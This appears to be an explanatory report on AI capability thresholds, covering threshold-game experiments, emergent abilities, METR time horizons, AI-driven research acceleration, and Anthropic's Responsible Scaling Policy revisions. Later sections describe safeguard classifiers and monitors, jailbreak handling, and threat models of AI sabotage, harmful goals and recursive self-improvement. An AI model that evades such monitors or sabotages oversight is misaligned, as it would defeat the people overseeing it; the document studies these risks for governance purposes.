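When students knew the threshold, they had a strong reason to cooperate. If all ten gave 15 chips, each finished with €32.50. A student who gave nothing while the others gave 15 would leave the pool at 135 chips, trigger the loss and finish with €22.75.

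With an uncertain threshold, the incentive to cooperate was much weaker. Once the pool held 100 chips, each further chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each member. Including the ordinary payment, a €1 chip brought the group €2 but returned only €0.20 to the student who bought it.

| | Average chips given | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
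| Known threshold, known loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Known threshold, uncertain loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain threshold, known loss | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Uncertain threshold, uncertain loss | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding disaster. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and none of them avoided it. When students knew the threshold, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged, but more than three-quarters gave less than they had pledged when they didn't know it.

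Groups still contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg reported that groups gave an average of 49 chips when harm grew gradually and there was no disaster to avoid, and 77 when there was the threat of a disaster at an unknown point. That is some evidence for describing a risk as a line not to cross, even if nobody can say exactly where the line is, but the increase fell far short of what the groups needed.

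Cooperation returns only when uncertainty about the threshold is very small. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) tested the researchers' theoretical prediction that groups could cooperate if the possible thresholds covered a range of less than about 16 chips. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups gave enough to be certain of avoiding disaster, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed.

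A warning partway through can help if it is precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played ten rounds of a similar game. At first, players knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, which did not significantly raise their contributions. Others learned that it was between $108 and $132, and they gave significantly more. At a threshold of $120, 70% of these groups would have avoided disaster, compared with 30% of the groups that received no warning. With ten groups of each kind, this difference could be due to chance.

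### Why AI companies are not like the students

The students couldn't move the threshold, and they automatically lost money if they crossed it. In his earlier theory, Barrett wrote that with a known threshold "nature herself enforces" the agreement. But a company's published capability threshold is only its guess at where the danger begins, and the company can rewrite it, or cross it without necessarily suffering any harm. Publishing a threshold therefore does not recreate the conditions under which the students cooperated.

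AI companies also use different thresholds. Anterola and colleagues found that a model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it is expected to add. They propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. Every company would then know when to act, but the thresholds would not establish where the danger begins.

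The students' contributions also added up, so a generous member could make up for a mean one, whereas a careful AI company can't always make up for a careless one. In Case B, if a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the public suffers 300 units of harm even if the first company withholds its own. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem" and note that Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society only if others offer similar protection.

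Finally, the students gained nothing by getting ahead of one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants raced each other, moving 1.5 steps forward for unsafe development and 1 for safe development. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. In an unplanned further analysis, players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also tended to encourage it. If companies behave similarly, one that would have held back a model at 12 might release it because a rival had just released its own.

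## Do dangerous AI capabilities arrive suddenly?

In Case B, a company's model went from 6 to 12 in a single release, and a safety margin that had worked against slow growth gave no protection. Whether companies should plan for such jumps depends partly on whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually as models grow, which researchers have debated since 2022.

### Abilities that only large models have

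Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples from published results. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

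A model's failure on a test can be misleading. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google later beat chance with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

Some techniques also help only large models. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only once models reached about 100 billion parameters. A company that gets no benefit from a technique on one model can't assume it will fail on the next. The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed either. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data might produce it in a smaller model.

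If dangerous abilities behave like this, a company can't foresee them by testing small models and extending the trend.

### All-or-nothing scoring

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. On an addition problem, a model usually gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each of L digits right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of a fully correct answer is

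p × p × … × p = p^L

Under this formula, a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the success rate on a long task. If a model succeeds at each of 50 steps 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time.

Suppose a company halves its model's error rate with every release:

| Release | Errors per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
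|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 53% |

The model improves at a steady rate, but a tester who counts only completed tasks sees almost no successes for two releases and then a rapid rise. If the tester gave the second model 100 attempts, it would have a 60% chance of failing every one.

Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's multiplication and addition. When they rescored the same answers by how far each was from the correct one, the jump disappeared and performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, and found that over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two strict scoring methods.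 They also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would start to rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the scoring argument did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

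### Why smooth progress can still be dangerous

A working attack is also all-or-nothing, so the argument about scoring doesn't settle the policy question. Someone who gets 49 of the 50 steps in making a pathogen right may end up with nothing, and a hacker who gets past all but one of a bank's defences still can't move the money. The harm depends on the right-hand column of the table, which rises suddenly even when the middle column rises smoothly.

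The middle column is still useful as a warning. Between the first and third releases, the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, while the chance of a complete attack stays below 10%. A company that tests each stage separately, as OpenAI does in biology, could detect the danger a release or two before a test of whole attacks would show it. But it has to know the steps and be able to test each one. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a model that misunderstands its target may fail at many steps for the same reason. A model that notices its mistakes can also go back and correct them.

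The risk also depends on how many times an attacker can try. At the second release, a single attempt succeeds only 0.5% of the time, but an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Hackers can often retry with little time or expense, whereas someone growing a virus needs materials and weeks of work for each attempt. A company that tests a model's hacking ability with only a few attempts per task could therefore judge the model safe when a persistent attacker could already hack successfully with it.

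### A threshold in pretraining loss

Researchers have also looked for a better predictor of a model's abilities than its size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

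On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, exam questions and school mathematics problems in each language, models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. This threshold was about the same for all four tests, despite their different subjects and formats. Du and colleagues suspect that scores on these four didn't improve from the start because the tests were harder.

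Strict scoring does not fully explain this result. On the exam questions, the probability the models gave to the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2. A third measure, the Brier score, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always mean a model is doing better at the task.

Once the loss fell below 2.2, scores climbed gradually. A company tracking one of these abilities would have had no warning before it appeared, but some time to react before it became strong. The 2.2 figure applies only to models built and trained in the same way, and none of the tests covered dangerous abilities. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, and the loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic have since published have the same limitation.

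A survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not all. In some experiments, results split according to the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a training run. Two runs of the same design can then end up with different abilities, and a company could not predict from a model's size or design which abilities it would have.

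### Time horizons

Most of these experiments used models that are very weak by today's standards. For recent models, the best-known record of progress is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

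From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on the old tasks. In a year, the horizon grows to about 3 times its length if it doubles every seven months, about 10 times if it doubles every 109 days, and about 17 times if it doubles every 89 days. Growth has therefore sped up, although how much depends on the tasks. The larger set raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

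By May 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that level were unreliable. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR's staff scored evaluations designed by AI and considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

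The time horizon can also exaggerate a jump in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, requires a much larger improvement.

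The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the task times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at recent rates. If a company set a capability threshold at a particular time horizon, its models might therefore reach it about four months earlier or later than measured.

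### Do the gains carry over to real work?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's on its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tried six models on tasks from its own work and found that none met its standard for an employee.

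This is good evidence that METR's horizons overstate how soon AI will be able to do most jobs, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check whether an attack on software worked, so hacking ability is likely to improve at the faster pace. Abilities that depend on laboratory skill or on judging people may lag behind.

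### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores on individual benchmarks have risen even more steeply:

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench: reproducing the results of published research | About 20% (2024) | Close to the maximum | 15 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4: very hard mathematics | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| Remote Labor Index: real freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 13 months |
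| A hacking test, Moonshot's Kimi models | 33% (previous version) | 90.5% (K3.1 Pro, before Moonshot removed cyberattack material) | One version |

The CORE-Bench figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. QbitAI reported the FrontierMath result in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra achieved it on a revised version of the test. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of that name, measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic published the latest result on the index in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

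Percentage scores can make progress look more abrupt than it is. If most problems on a test are about equally hard, a steadily improving model will start to solve most of them at about the same time. But a company that uses such a test as an alarm still faces that steep rise in scores. In Anthropic's comparison on the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, released the same autumn, scored about 21%. An alarm set at 30% would not have gone off for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, but Fable 5.2 would have passed it by more than 11 points.

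The Kimi result is the only one in the table that directly measures a dangerous ability. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the score from 90.5% to 81%, which reversed only about a sixth of the rise since the previous version. Most of the improvement probably came from general gains in coding and reasoning, which a company can't remove without making the model less useful. OpenAI's Astra models also improved at hacking in 2026, by enough to reach the company's Critical threshold.

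### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI speeds up AI research, a company that relies on past experience will underestimate its next model. To measure this effect, a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

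The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

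METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published figures alone would fit a modest acceleration almost as well as a doubling.

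It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress sped up or took one large step. In a LessWrong comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and suggested that it shows a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models show a jump can't be the whole explanation. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Both readings include some acceleration. The same progress can also look more sudden to the public, who see only the released models, than to the company.

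A doubling in overall progress would imply a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the software. Let s be the earlier rate of progress from software, c the rate from computing power, and k the factor by which AI speeds up the software part. Overall progress doubles when

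k × s + c = 2 × (s + c), so k = 2 + c/s

Software progress must be 3 times as fast if software and computing power contributed equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed twice as much.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a range of 2 to 3 for this factor. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. In her simple model, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so AI must be making researchers' work 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

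Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, warns that the process could compound quickly, since better models would speed up the research that produces even better ones. Her own argument also suggests a limit, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to sustain the present pace.

### A threshold that nobody could see being crossed

Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra explains that under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, a model reaches the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

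In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

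METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold, while Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

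Progress approached the threshold gradually in this case, and the measurements were too imprecise to show whether Anthropic had crossed it. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. For a threshold like this, a rule for handling doubtful cases would matter more than a better definition of the threshold.

### Did anyone see it coming?

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd had expected more progress than most people did, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

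Specialists also underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year.

Company leaders were the exception, since Todd found their forecasts slightly too optimistic. The people who decide when to train and release models therefore can't easily say the overall pace surprised them. But they can forecast the overall pace and still not know what a particular model will do, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

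### How sudden is sudden enough to matter?

People who call a capability "sudden" may mean that it jumps instead of improving gradually, that it rises fast in calendar time, or that it surprises the people responsible for it. The evidence for jumps is mixed. Many apparent jumps look smooth when performance is scored differently, but some abilities stay at chance level for a long time before they start to improve, and the arrival of Mythos may have been a real jump.

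There is much better evidence that capabilities rise fast. Time horizons have doubled every three or four months since 2024, and on several hard benchmarks, models have gone from failing most tasks to solving most of them in little more than a year. Most outsiders expected slower progress. Company leaders roughly anticipated the pace but were surprised by some of the abilities that came with it.

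Even without a sudden jump in capabilities, a company can lose its safety margin if a model improves faster than the company can test it. At the average pace of 2018 to 2024, effective compute grew by a factor of 5.9 in six months, just within Anthropic's old sixfold margin. If it now grows by that factor every three months, it will grow by a factor of 5.9 × 5.9 ≈ 35 in six months.

The company would then have to test every three months to get the protection it once got from testing every six, and Anthropic has already stopped testing every three months because it considered that too frequent. METR needs at least one to two weeks just to run its time-horizon tasks on a new model, and it has to keep writing longer tasks as models become too capable for the old ones.

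## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause at capability thresholds?

Anthropic has used the threshold approach longer than any other AI company. It adopted the first threshold policy in 2023, acted on its biological-weapons threshold in May 2025, and withdrew its promise to pause nine months later.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards in place. A model reached the threshold for those safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models. It had not shown that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out either, and its policy required the safeguards in that case.

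Some of the safeguards keep users from getting dangerous help. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic described AI models called classifiers that would check each request, and the answer as the main model wrote it. Slower monitors would review conversations afterwards, with a model that was cheaper to run passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. If someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards, staff would retrain the classifiers to catch it. Vetted customers with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

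Other safeguards protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access to the weights, to let staff computers run only approved software, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

Because of the rule about doubtful cases, Anthropic acted without proof that a model had reached the threshold. If it had waited for proof, it would still have been waiting in February 2026, when it described its evidence on biology as ambiguous. By acting early, it may have restricted a harmless model and inconvenienced biologists. Anthropic judged the burden on the company reasonable.

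Safeguards don't always work, though. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed that August that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits this promise. It still lists capability thresholds, but gives two sets of measures for each. Anthropic plans to adopt the first set whatever its competitors do. It thinks every frontier developer would need to adopt the second to keep the risk of catastrophe low, but says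 it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
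| New chemical or biological weapons: significant help for expert-backed teams, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 | Extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threats | The same argument, but covering well-resourced attackers |
| High-stakes sabotage: AI with enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that the AI will not commit such sabotage |
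| Automated research: two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and test models' behaviour | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious staff and models with dangerous goals |

The first row still works much like the old policy, because a known ability triggers a known set of safeguards. In the other rows, Anthropic promises much less than it recommends, most of all on security. For the most capable models, it recommends roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means protection against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic itself promises only projects that might lead to stronger security.

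*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that Anthropic changed its starting point for future models without weakening any safeguard it already had. Version 2.2 started from strict requirements, which Anthropic could lower if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 starts from looser requirements, which Anthropic tightens if its competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

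Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was finding hard to rule out. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to argue that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with the much higher one in the last row of the table. Anthropic still examined the danger, having already begun to publish voluntary reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, but it gave up the duty to show that it had made the risk acceptable.

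### When would Anthropic still have to wait?

An appendix on competitors in version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that reaches the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument, in which case Anthropic must delay until it matches their precautions.

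Neither duty applies in a close race in which one competitor is careless. The first requires a clear lead, which Anthropic would not have, and the second does not apply if even one company lacks a strong safety argument. Biological risk alone does not trigger either duty, so Anthropic would not have to delay a model that could help design a new pathogen but could not speed up AI research.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and costs no more to implement, but it does not promise to delay a model while doing so.

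### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and the behaviour of its models. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. The company hopes the roadmap will put the same pressure on staff as the old requirements did.

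By 2 April, five weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the security goal with more detailed ones. Launching a project is much easier than making a model secure, so meeting these goals shows that Anthropic is working on the roadmap, but not yet that it will make sacrifices to follow it.

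Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which a policy based on public releases would miss. Williams and Freund found that no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

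The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what to do about the risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model at the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not assess its conclusions. The reviewer receives an almost complete copy and has 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic may not restrict what the reviewer publishes, apart from confidential information. However, Anthropic decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and its executives, board or Trust decide whether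 the cuts are large enough to require a review.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In the post that accompanied version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It had hoped that when a model reached one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But as models approached the thresholds, Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed them.

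Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended.

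A rough calculation shows how far a trial can fall behind. METR's time horizons for software tasks have doubled about every 89 days since 2024. If biological ability grew at the same pace, then over a six-month trial it would increase by a factor of

2^(182/89) ≈ 4

The trial would carefully measure a model a quarter as capable as the company's latest one. Biological ability may well grow more slowly than this, since laboratory skill is harder to train than coding. But even at half that pace, the newest model would be twice as capable as the one in the trial.

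The second reason was that governments had done little. California, New York and the EU had begun to require safety frameworks, but US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The ambiguity contributed to this inaction, because Anthropic had no clear finding it could use to press governments for stronger rules.

Anthropic's third reason was that it could not meet the highest requirements alone. It had met the ASL-3 requirements at a reasonable cost. But RAND described its own top security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

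In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if it paused while other developers continued without strong safeguards, the least careful of them would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not arisen yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is strongest when a careless competitor is already ahead, since a pause would then do little to limit the most dangerous models. It is weaker when Anthropic is slightly ahead, because Anthropic could then be the first to build a dangerous model and justify it by pointing to the companies just behind. Each of those companies could make the same argument about Anthropic.

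Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to announce that a model had reached a higher threshold, because the announcement would have triggered very expensive requirements or even a pause. The new policy makes these consequences less severe, which should make it easier for the company to be honest about its models but also reduces how much protection the announcement brings.

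### Four revisions between April and July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the automated-research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers |
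| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the automated-research threshold again, required Anthropic to disclose redactions, and guaranteed complete risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

None of these versions restores the promise to pause. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix on competitors doesn't cover, which leaves the choice to the company. The Trust's new powers are a bigger improvement, because people with no financial stake in the company can now have its reasoning checked even if no model has reached a threshold.

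The new biology threshold is more concrete than the one in February's version 3.0, which used the wording "significantly help". A model now meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, and if the resulting weapon could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Assessors can at least ask such specialists what they contribute and test whether a model can do the same.

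The threshold for automated research caused more trouble. "Doubling the rate of progress" could have meant doubling the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. If computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would grow as much in one year as it normally does in two, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

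In July, Anthropic decided that a model would not reach the threshold if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the rate of progress, but AI restored it to normal. The model would not count, even though progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI. This exclusion fits Anthropic's aim of identifying the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means that research could depend heavily on AI before the threshold takes effect. Anthropic added a separate test for this, which a model passes if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

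### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. Its policy had always allowed for revisions, and since 2024 it had included the exception for careless competitors. Williams and Freund therefore think the promise to pause was always conditional, and they had never considered a pause likely. They also think Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding.

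*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects evidence of how Anthropic staff had described the policy. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear". He later said he had meant only that the lines in the policy were clear, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

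Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that the company's early wording and many staff statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. He also said that early discussions of something like version 3.0 were open to staff in January 2025, which means people at Anthropic were discussing a looser policy before the company put the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

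Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice, and he does not think the company should have paused just because it had said it would. He objects that Anthropic now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to its own leaders and on their judgement that the benefits exceed the risks. Outsiders no longer have a rule to hold those leaders to and can only decide whether to trust them. He also doubts that the fear of missing a public goal will motivate Anthropic as strongly as the fear of having to stop.

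Williams and Freund had a similar first reaction but became more positive. They compare three choices Anthropic would have had if it could not build adequate safeguards. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have used its exception for competitors, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it was not. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than have commitments it will not keep.

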